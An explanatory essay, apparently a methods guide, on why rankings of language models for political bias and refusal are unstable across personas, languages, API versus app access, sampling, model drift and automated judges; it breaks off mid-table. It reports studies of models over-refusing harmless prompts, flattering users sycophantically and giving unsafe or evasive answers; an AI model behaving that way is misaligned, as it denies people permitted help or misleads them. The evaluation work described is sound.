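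Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt's large share is "partly by construction", since they designed the personas to span the political range. They argue that the model's small share is not a product of this design, because models that resisted the personas would have raised it. But the shares have to add up to 100 percent, so using extreme personas raises the system prompt's share and shrinks the others. With only the moderate personas, the model's share would probably have been larger. The figures show how far an operator can push these models, but they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary evaluator's system prompt matters.

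The interaction matters more for rankings. It was more than three times as large as the model effect on the economic axis and seven times as large on the society axis. Those shares imply that the models' economic scores under one persona correlate with their scores under another at only about 0.2 on average, and that the correlation for society scores is close to zero. A ranking made under one of these personas would therefore barely predict the ranking under another. Some of this reordering may matter little, because an extreme persona brings all the models close to the same end of the scale, where small gaps decide the order.

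The study also supports the point about starting positions. On scales from 0 to 100, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. Yet the models ended up closer to the left end of the economic scale with the left-wing persona than to the right end with the right-wing one. They moved further under the right-wing persona mainly because most had started on the left.

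A system prompt with no political content had a much smaller effect in this setting. A 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer" moved DeepSeek's model by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four most extreme personas. This check covered only one model, and instructions about style can do little to change answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the Washington Post's test, where models wrote their own answers, a word limit had a large effect even though it didn't mention politics.

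An evaluator who uses the same system prompt for every model still has to consider what the models are told about the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues had 13 models comment on 450 invented news items about policy disputes. They varied whether the model was told the user's political identity and whether it was told the user's opinion. The models that shifted most towards a stated opinion were not necessarily those that shifted most towards a stated identity. For five of the models, the researchers also assigned a persona through the system prompt. The persona changed the model's starting position but had a limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then moved it.

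### Sixteen languages

Evaluators who publish in English usually test in English, but many people use the same models in other languages. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport. On each topic and in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers converted the passages into numerical representations of their meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the arguments for and against apart. They then used it to place the neutral passages between the two sides. The average position of each set of ten neutral passages is its "neutral point".

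About 88 percent of the variance was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the ten requests were worded differently. Of the remaining 12 percent, language and its combination with topic explained 62 percent, about five times as much as the 12 percent explained by all the terms involving the model. Topic alone explained the other 26 percent.

Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. On public transport, the neutral point in Chinese was 1.2 standardised units closer to the "in favour" side than in Portuguese, and the difference went in the same direction for all 11 models. On most other topics, the gap narrowed or reversed. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a Portuguese test by adding a fixed number to every score.

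The models largely shared these patterns. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after allowing for noise. The shared part of the shift acts as a house effect. Running the public transport questions in Chinese instead of Portuguese would change the overall level of the results, but the shared part of the shift could not change the models' ranking.

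The part of the language effect that differs between models can still change their ranking. Terms specific to a model and a language accounted for 1.3 percent of the total variance, compared with 0.04 percent for stable differences between models. The models hardly differed on average, so even a small interaction could reorder them. Readers would learn very little from a ranking of these 11 models by neutral point, whatever the language tested. The models differed much more on a second measure, in which an AI judge compared matching passages for and against each position. The judge rated 69 percent of the pairs from Cohere's Aya Expanse as even-handed and 99.6 percent of those from Gemini 3 Flash.

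The neutral point compares a model's neutral writing with that model's own arguments in the same language. It therefore doesn't measure left or right, and it could move because the arguments changed while the neutral writing stayed the same. The language effect also includes the effect of translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase in the prompts once, and two automated checks both flagged 124 of the 1,770 translations as possible problems. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within one language moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Poor translation could explain some of the language effect, but to explain all of it, it would have to move the neutral point considerably more than swapping synonyms does.

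### Persian and English

ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared two languages on a subject where a shift is easier to interpret. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about the war and about antisemitic claims, repeating each question ten times in each language. They wrote the questions for an imagined user who had come across conspiracy theories. The report lists eight prompts and 800 responses, but eight prompts would have produced only 640, and one of its examples is numbered "Prompt 10".

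All four models were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. Asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini consistently called the term antisemitic in English but mostly discussed national interests and geopolitics in Persian. Grok firmly denied in English that Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", but some of its Persian answers denied it only "in the strictest sense".

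ADL separates differences of interpretation from gaps in knowledge. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common derogatory adjective, while English readers immediately recognise its translation as a slur, so the two versions of that question differ in connotation as well as language. This kind of difference doesn't explain other failures, such as several of Claude's Persian answers treating the war as hypothetical when its English answers gave the date it began. The researchers collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. ChatGPT may have searched the web less often for the Persian questions, in which case the language changed which tools the model used as well as what it wrote.

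The researchers read the responses closely but did not score them, so their report can support a claim that all four models were worse in Persian, but it cannot show whether the models ranked differently. Most of the analysis relied on English translations by a Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 randomly chosen responses and some of the key examples. A flat translation could have made the Persian answers seem more evasive than they were.

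### API and consumer app

A consumer app adds context that the evaluator did not write, such as built-in system instructions and memories of earlier chats. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) lists both among the reasons an app and an API can answer the same question differently, and companies do not document all of these settings.

Companies whose models do badly in API tests often make this point. In 2024, Proof News tested five models on questions about voting, and Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Google and Meta said they expected their consumer chatbots to best reflect their work on accurate voting information, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. OpenAI objected to Convovo's midterm test on similar grounds.

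A test of voting information before the 2026 midterms led to the same dispute. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test replied that it had found comparable results on the web (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

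Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran a much larger comparison. They sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the app within seconds of each other, five times each. They switched off personalisation, started a new chat for every question, and disabled web search or, for Gemini, told the model not to use it. Across nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the models scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API. The average correlation between the API and app rankings was 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from 12 to 63 percent, but only 0.11 on one where they ranged from 92 to 96 percent.

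Two of the benchmarks measured conduct. One tested for sycophancy by describing a personal conflict in two opposite versions and checking whether the model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API than in the app, and one version of Gemini did 19 points better. The other benchmark tested for social bias. GPT-5.4 Thinking did 1.3 points better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points worse in the app. With only 200 questions, that reversal could be due to chance.

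For five of the models, Wang and colleagues added system prompts that had circulated publicly and supposedly came from the apps, but the average gap between API and app, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also could not confirm that a company runs exactly the same model in both places, so some of the gap may come from differences between models.

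These results only partly support the companies' objection. API scores can misrepresent an app, but the app does not always behave better. The sycophancy result shows this, and so does *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both routes and found lower hostility scores through the API. On voting advice, however, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused the question that their API versions had answered in Convovo's test. Companies may add safeguards to their apps for particular subjects, such as elections, without making the apps safer in general.

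Testing in apps is slow, and companies' terms of service may restrict automated use. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 1,350 pairs of prompts in Anthropic's even-handedness test would take 54 hours for a single model. A faster option is to run the full test through the API and repeat a random sample of the questions in each app. If the gap between API and app scores is about the same for every model, the API ranking probably holds for the apps too, even though the scores themselves differ.

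## How many questions, how many repeats and which version of the model

Two evaluators who agreed on the task, the context and the judge would still get somewhat different scores by chance. They would choose different questions and phrase them differently, and the models' answers would vary from run to run. Repeating each question reduces only the effect of this run-to-run variation.

### Three sources of chance

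Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use the law of total variance to give each source its own term. Let Y be 1 if an answer gets a certain label, such as "left-only", and 0 if it does not. D is the item, P is the wording and E means an average:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var(Y | D, P)]

The first term measures how much a model's average differs between items, the second how much it differs between wordings of the same item, and the third how much variation remains when item and wording are both fixed. The invented figures below are one model's probabilities of giving a left-only answer.

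| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Each item's average is 0.35 from the overall average of 0.55, so the item term is 0.35², or 0.1225. Each wording of item A is 0.1 from that item's average, and each wording of item B is 0.2 from its average, so the wording term is (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.10 over the four cells, so the draw term is 0.10. The total is 0.2475, of which items account for about 50 percent, draws for about 40 percent and wordings for about 10 percent.

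Romanou and colleagues measured these terms on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where Y meant a correct answer. They paraphrased the questions and added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and personas. These changes accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers drew only one answer per wording and so could not separate the second term from the third. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, though even one swapped pair counted as an altered ranking.

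Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the variance due to repeat draws from the variance due to the prompt. They had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 draws per prompt. Repeat draws accounted for 11 percent of the variance in the ideas' originality, and the prompt for 36 percent. For the number of ideas, the shares were 34 and 4 percent. The shares depend on what the evaluator scores, so they can't be assumed to hold for a test of political bias. The study also used only one item, so it couldn't measure variance between items.

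### Thirty questions asked many times

A published score is an average over many answers, and averaging shrinks the terms at different rates. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that divides each term by the number of things the evaluator averaged over. Without its terms for judges and temperature, it is:

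variance of the score = items / N + shared wording / V + item-specific wording / (N × V) + draws / (N × V × R)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of draws. "Shared wording" is an effect that a prompt has on every item, such as the effect of the Washington Post's 30-word limit. It shrinks only if the evaluator tries other prompts, not if they add questions.

The formula helps reconcile two results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance in single answers to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributed only 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score to wording and about 80 percent to the questions. Wording effects that differ from question to question largely cancel out in an average over 200 questions. The differences between Messing's four prompts were also milder than typos and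 stray quotation marks.

The number of repeats affects only the last term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which a model's probability of giving a particular answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The standard errors below apply that case to a short political test. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

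| Design | Answers per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, asked once | 30 | 9.1 |
| 30 questions, asked 5 times | 150 | 6.2 |
| 30 questions, asked 100 times | 3,000 | 5.3 |
| 120 questions, asked once | 120 | 4.6 |
| 150 questions, asked once | 150 | 4.1 |

Asking 120 questions once each is more precise than asking 30 questions 100 times each, and it requires a twenty-fifth as many answers. If a model always answers a question the same way, repeats don't reduce the error, which stays at 9.1 points with 30 questions. Setting the temperature to zero has the same effect in Miller's example. It removes the random draws, but it also turns every probability into a definite yes or no, which makes the questions differ more.

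An evaluator who treats 150 answers to 30 questions as 150 independent observations will report an error of 4.1 points when the true figure is 6.2 or more. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns against this mistake and recommends resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

Questions on the same topic cause a similar problem. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Anthropic's even-handedness test has 1,350 pairs of prompts but only 150 topics. The one-point gap between Grok (96 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95 percent) could be chance, since its standard error would be about 0.8 points if the pairs were independent and about 2.4 points if all the pairs on a topic gave the same result.

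### The Washington Post's ranking with error bars

For a share p of n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). Gab's Arya gave left-only answers to 50 percent of the Post's 30 questions, according to Mediaite, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. Grok's, at 40 percent, is 8.9. To compare two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, an analyst adds the squares of their errors and takes the root:

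√(9.1² + 8.9²) ≈ 12.8

The 10-point gap between Arya and Grok is smaller than its standard error, so we can't tell from these data which ranks higher. The gap between GPT-5.5 (80 percent) and Gemini (7 percent) is 73 points, with a standard error of 8.6, which is too large to be due to chance.

Repeating this for all 15 pairs gives each model a range of ranks. Its best possible rank is just below the models that are clearly above it, and its worst is just above those that are clearly below it. With 15 comparisons, one may well look significant by luck, so the last column applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *evalci* applies this correction to every pair of models.

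| Model | Left-only answers | Published rank | Range, each pair tested alone | Range, corrected for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 2 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Arya | 50% | 3 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 4 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An exact test would suit such small counts better and would widen some of these ranges by one place. Gemini's last place is secure and GPT-5.5 is near the top, but the four models ranked between those two could be in almost any order.

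These calculations waste information, because all six models answered the same questions. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and then averages the differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the same questions draw left-only answers from both models, the covariance is positive and the error is smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. An unpaired comparison with one answer per question can distinguish two models only if they differ by about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Repeats are therefore more useful for finding the order of two models than for finding the level of either. Wang studied only tests with correct answers, where models tend to find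 the same questions hard, and political tests may show less overlap.

Pairing answers by question could not settle the order of every two models in the Post's table. Arya gave 15 left-only answers and Grok gave 12. The clearest possible difference would be if Arya also gave left-only answers to all 12 of Grok's questions, so that the models differed on only three questions, all in the same direction. Three coin tosses come out all alike a quarter of the time, so even then the order would remain uncertain. DeepSeek and Arya are six answers apart, and six tosses come out all alike only 3 percent of the time. The labels for individual questions could therefore settle the order of that pair, at least before any correction for multiple comparisons.

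Because the error in a comparison depends on the pair of models, one error bar per model can mislead. In Wang's example, two similar models both differ greatly from a third, and the order of the two similar models may be clear even though their bars overlap. Some published bars are also too short because they include only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, such bars separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's reanalysis, which also accounts for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, separates none of them.

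### What the questions represent

All these standard errors treat the items as a random sample from some larger set. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Someone who cares only about the Post's 30 questions can ignore the item term, and a few repeats would then be enough to determine most of the ranking. Readers of a headline about "AI chatbots" want to know about political questions in general, so the item term matters for them.

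Some tests sample their questions from a real population. OpenAI drew a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and a random sample of that kind supports a standard error for the traffic it came from. The Post's list was hand-picked, not sampled from a population, so the 9-point error describes only how much the score might vary if the same people kept writing questions in the same way. It doesn't cover the questions another team would have written.

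That second difference can be much larger. For example, when the critic dropped the fringe questions, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell by more than half. Adding more questions chosen in the original way would not reveal such a house effect. Messing similarly points out that a test for toxic language can be very precise and still incomplete if it omits coded hate speech.

An evaluator can do better by first defining a population, such as all the bills before a parliament in one year or all the political requests users sent in one month, and then drawing items from it at random within each topic. An evaluator with a hand-picked list can make the results more informative by publishing the score for each topic and showing how the ranking changes when each topic is left out in turn.

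### Models that change under the same name

A score can also go out of date, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, for example by changing its safety filters or default settings, while the name still refers to the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

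The largest early record of such changes in politics is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put more than 12,000 questions, built from 573 basic questions and 22 variations of the prompt, to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions concerned the state of the race. Others had answers that events should not affect, so a change in those answers pointed to a change in the model. The researchers found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The shifts were often mild, but they persisted across questions. All 12 models are now long out of date.

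Later studies found variation ranging from slight to drastic. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations, through consumer apps, to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same action. The first two rows exclude Mistral's chatbot.

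| Comparison | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day (except two settings of Claude Opus 5) | 0.67–0.88 |

Much of the increase between the first two rows appeared after one day. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions daily but used the same order for both of a day's runs, so the new order probably caused that early increase. Drift over the following 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points.

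Sudden changes to the service mattered more. Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its answers from 25 days apart differed by about 1.0 point, more than the answers of two different chatbots did. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual on six days, and its answers shifted on exactly those days. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes. An evaluator who tested on one of those days would have published an unrepresentative score, and repeating the questions that afternoon would have produced a similar one.

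Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks. Vasilyev reports that they found a small drift to the right, often coinciding with new releases, and more hedging.

A more drastic case comes from *SpiralBench*, a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the test's August 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with an October rerun through the same API name. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as intense as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

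Facchini's own test covered 13 months. Models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Every model tested at any date had that preference, so the direction of the bias stayed the same even though its size changed. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

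### Separating the version from the evaluator

If one evaluator tests a model in March and another tests its successor in September, the difference between their scores reflects both the change of model and the difference in method. In the score equation, the two evaluators have not measured the same model i. If a table lists both results under "Grok" or "ChatGPT", readers will take the combined difference for a house effect or, if they trust both methods, for a change in the model.

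The surest remedy is for the second evaluator to rerun the first one's method before changing it. The Post's critic did this and reproduced GPT-5.5's score, so a model update cannot explain the lower scores under the critic's own settings. If the method has to change, both evaluators can include an older model that is still available. Its score should stay the same unless the change in method affects it or the provider has altered the model. Open-weight models work best for this because an evaluator can keep a copy.

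Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can put new questions to it, though others can still relabel any saved answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two Grok releases. Grok 3 no longer accepts queries, so the comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved the earlier conversations.

An evaluator needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary before attributing any difference to drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, the same version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions, so only changes beyond that could count as drift.

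Kaplan also shows that a model's name and date do not fully identify what an evaluator tested. A small reasoning model trained on a mixture of correct and harmful medical advice behaved normally until the harmful share reached 90 percent, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose. Users and companies often change reasoning effort to save time or money, so evaluators should record this setting along with the exact model identifier, the access route and the dates of testing.

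## Who or what labels the answers

Once an evaluator has collected the models' answers, a judge has to label each one before anyone can count refusals and rank the models. Two judges can score the same answers differently, which sometimes changes the ranking.

### Four kinds of judge

Four kinds of judge can label the answers. The cheapest is a keyword match, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that". A trained classifier learns one sorting job from labelled examples. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that follows written labelling instructions. The last kind is a human coder. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made classifiers learn from generic data and may miss how a particular application declines requests.

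Keyword matching tends to miss refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) checked automatic labels against hand labels for 50 answers to harmful instructions. The phrase list never flagged a compliant answer as a refusal, but it caught only 36 percent of the refusals. A version of Meta's classifier Llama Guard caught 84 percent and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the compliant answers. Phrase lists did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where they agreed with the consensus of three human coders on 90.0 percent of answers, compared with 96.3 percent for the classifier WildGuard. How well a phrase list works evidently depends on how the tested models word their refusals.

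That dependence can turn the choice of judge into a house-by-model interaction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a phrase list on several versions of Google's Gemma that had refused harmless questions. Llama Guard usually found fewer refusals than the phrase list on the fine-tuned versions. It found more on the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions (3.2 percent against 0.4 percent), probably because base models rarely use stock refusal phrases. Phrase lists will also miss evasive answers to political questions. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), Chinese models often avoid sensitive topics by changing the subject, leaving information out or repeating the state's account.

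### What counts as a refusal

Judges also work from different definitions. The judge's instructions in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) include rules for six difficult cases. A reply that only stresses the importance of care counts as a refusal, because it gives the user nothing to act on. An answer that stays on a harmful topic but omits the usable details also counts as a refusal. A request for missing information counts as ambiguous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Its judges would probably have labelled the answer without usable details as safe compliance, since it is on topic and harmless.

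Evaluators disagree most clearly about disclaimers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an answer that does everything the user asked but adds a disclaimer as a partial refusal. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, caveats, warnings and apologies do not affect whether an answer counts as compliant. A model that attached a warning to every answer would have a partial refusal rate of 100 percent under the first definition and a refusal rate of zero under Anthropic's. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) adds a category for irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which an evaluator with only two labels has to assign to one of the two.

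Even when everyone agrees that an answer is a refusal, someone has to decide how to score it. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a setting that passed refused questions to an older Claude model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the pair came second with 93.18 percent. Counting the refusals as wrong answers lowered the score to 55.56 percent and the rank to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

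Definitions of slant also differ. The Dartmouth and Stanford survey measured users' perception of slant, which Stanford Graduate School of Business presents as a practical standard for companies that want broadly trusted models. Anthropic's judge compares two answers to opposite requests and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Two equally good one-sided essays would pass this test, though the Post's reporter would have labelled both as one-sided. OpenAI counts declining a political question as a sign of bias only if its own rulebook, the Model Spec, gives no valid reason to decline, so its judge must also interpret the Model Spec.

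### How judging errors change a score

Suppose a share t of a model's answers are refusals by the evaluator's own definition. The judge catches a share s of them, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share f of the other answers, which is its false-positive rate. The refusals it reports are the ones it catches plus the false alarms:

observed rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f = f + (s − f) × t

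If a judge flags the same share of refusals (s) and the same share of other answers (f) for every model, the observed gap between two models' refusal rates is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). The judge shrinks the gap but keeps the order, provided that s is greater than f. It also misstates each model's refusal rate, by an amount that depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity (s) of 90 percent and a false-positive rate (f) of 30 percent, which overstates any true rate below 75 percent and understates any above it.

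The models' ranking can change when the judge's error rates differ between models. In the invented example below, model A refuses plainly and the judge detects 95 percent of its refusals. Model B refuses more often but indirectly, and the judge detects only 70 percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 20% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
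| Observed refusal rate | 20.6% | 19.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both | 20.0% | 18.3% |

For A, the observed rate is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.206. For B, it is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.190. A refuses less often than B but appears to refuse more often, and sampling more answers would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

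### Correcting the score with human labels

An evaluator can estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of the answers that the judge has already labelled. Solving the equation for t then gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With each model's own error rates, the formula recovers the true rates of 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B. If people label only A's answers and the evaluator applies A's error rates to both models, the formula gives B 18.3 percent and the order is still wrong. No shared pair of error rates could correct the order, because the formula would subtract the same number from both scores and divide both by the same number. The human-labelled sample therefore has to include answers from every model in the ranking.

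*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. The test compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, for which an answer key gave the true scores. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points worse, and the shared correction increased that deficit to 33.0 points. The same formula with separate error rates for each model produced an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

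The formula failed because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where s − f was only 0.09, and dividing by a number that small magnifies every error. A different method worked better. It takes the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average over all the answers and its average over the labelled ones, giving a poor judge little weight. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this kind of method more precise than the 1978 formula.

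Biology was the harder of the two subjects in Fiedler's main comparison. In mathematics, s − f was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The true gap between the models was close to zero, and the second method came within about a point of it, but the raw judge and the shared correction still showed clear differences. Marking exam answers is also harder than spotting most refusals, so these errors are larger than a refusal test would normally have. Fiedler recommends publishing s and f for each model with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between models.

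Human labels are expensive, and the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use can estimate how many the invented example would need. With an unlimited number of judged answers and 200 human labels per model, the corrected 5-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 3 points, too large to establish which model ranks higher. With 400 human labels per model, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Without the judge, 400 human labels per model would give a standard error of about 3 points, so the judge halves the number of human labels needed for that level of precision in this example. None of these figures includes the error from the choice of questions.

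The correction does not work when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no faults in conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. A published refusal rate of 0 percent is therefore no evidence that a model never refuses unless people have also read some of its answers.

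### Judges that answer different questions

Careful judges can still disagree often. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven judges label 563,216 answers from 16 models as harmful or safe. Most of the requests were harmful or borderline. The overall kappa, calculated with a version for more than two judges, was 0.232, and kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.033 to 0.668.

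The two judges that agreed least ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions. One used the scoring rules of StrongReject, a test of how far a model complies with a harmful request, and the other was a general safety judge. The two judges that agreed most used rules based on SorryBench and AILuminate and ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In this panel, a judge's instructions apparently mattered more than which company made its model. Jeon and colleagues describe the disagreement as systematic. Some judges check whether the model complied with the request, and others check whether the text falls into a listed category of harm.

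The researchers then kept only the answers that every judge had called safe or that at least five of the seven had called harmful. This removed 45 percent of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. Deleting the answers on which judges disagree is bound to raise their agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the judges are reliable. An evaluator who filtered answers this way before ranking models would also drop more answers from models that tend to give borderline replies.

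High agreement in a validation study may not carry over to a new test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges performed close to chance when the models, response styles and topics differed from those in earlier validation studies. The researchers checked only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample contained more hard cases than an ordinary test would.

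### Refusal rates across tests and judges

Al Hasan and Biswas ran the largest audit of whether refusal rankings are reliable. They collected 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts and had two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, label the answers. The main measure was over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines.

The models ranked only roughly the same on the two sets of prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, far more than any other model. In XSTest, which uses questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, it refused 1.6 percent and ranked in the lower half for refusals. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.76. Models that rarely refused on one set, such as DeepSeek's and Mistral's, also rarely refused on the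 other, so most of the changes in rank were among models that refuse more. Some of those changes are noise, because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts.

A ranking by refusals from this audit would barely change with a different judge, but a ranking by unsafe answers might. The over-refusal rates the two judges found had a correlation of 0.990, and for Llama 3.1 8B on one set they were 8.61 and 8.71 percent. For unsafe answers to harmful prompts, the correlation was only 0.356. One judge found unsafe content in 0.11 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the other in 1.12 percent. They disagreed mainly about answers that gave partial or indirect help or opened with a warning.

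One of these rankings also does not predict the other. Across the 21 models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with unsafe answers (−0.03). Airavata refused many harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, found a milder mismatch in Chinese. They gave four models 9,415 risky questions, most of them reworded to disguise the request.

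| Model | Answers with a refusal phrase | Unsafe answers |
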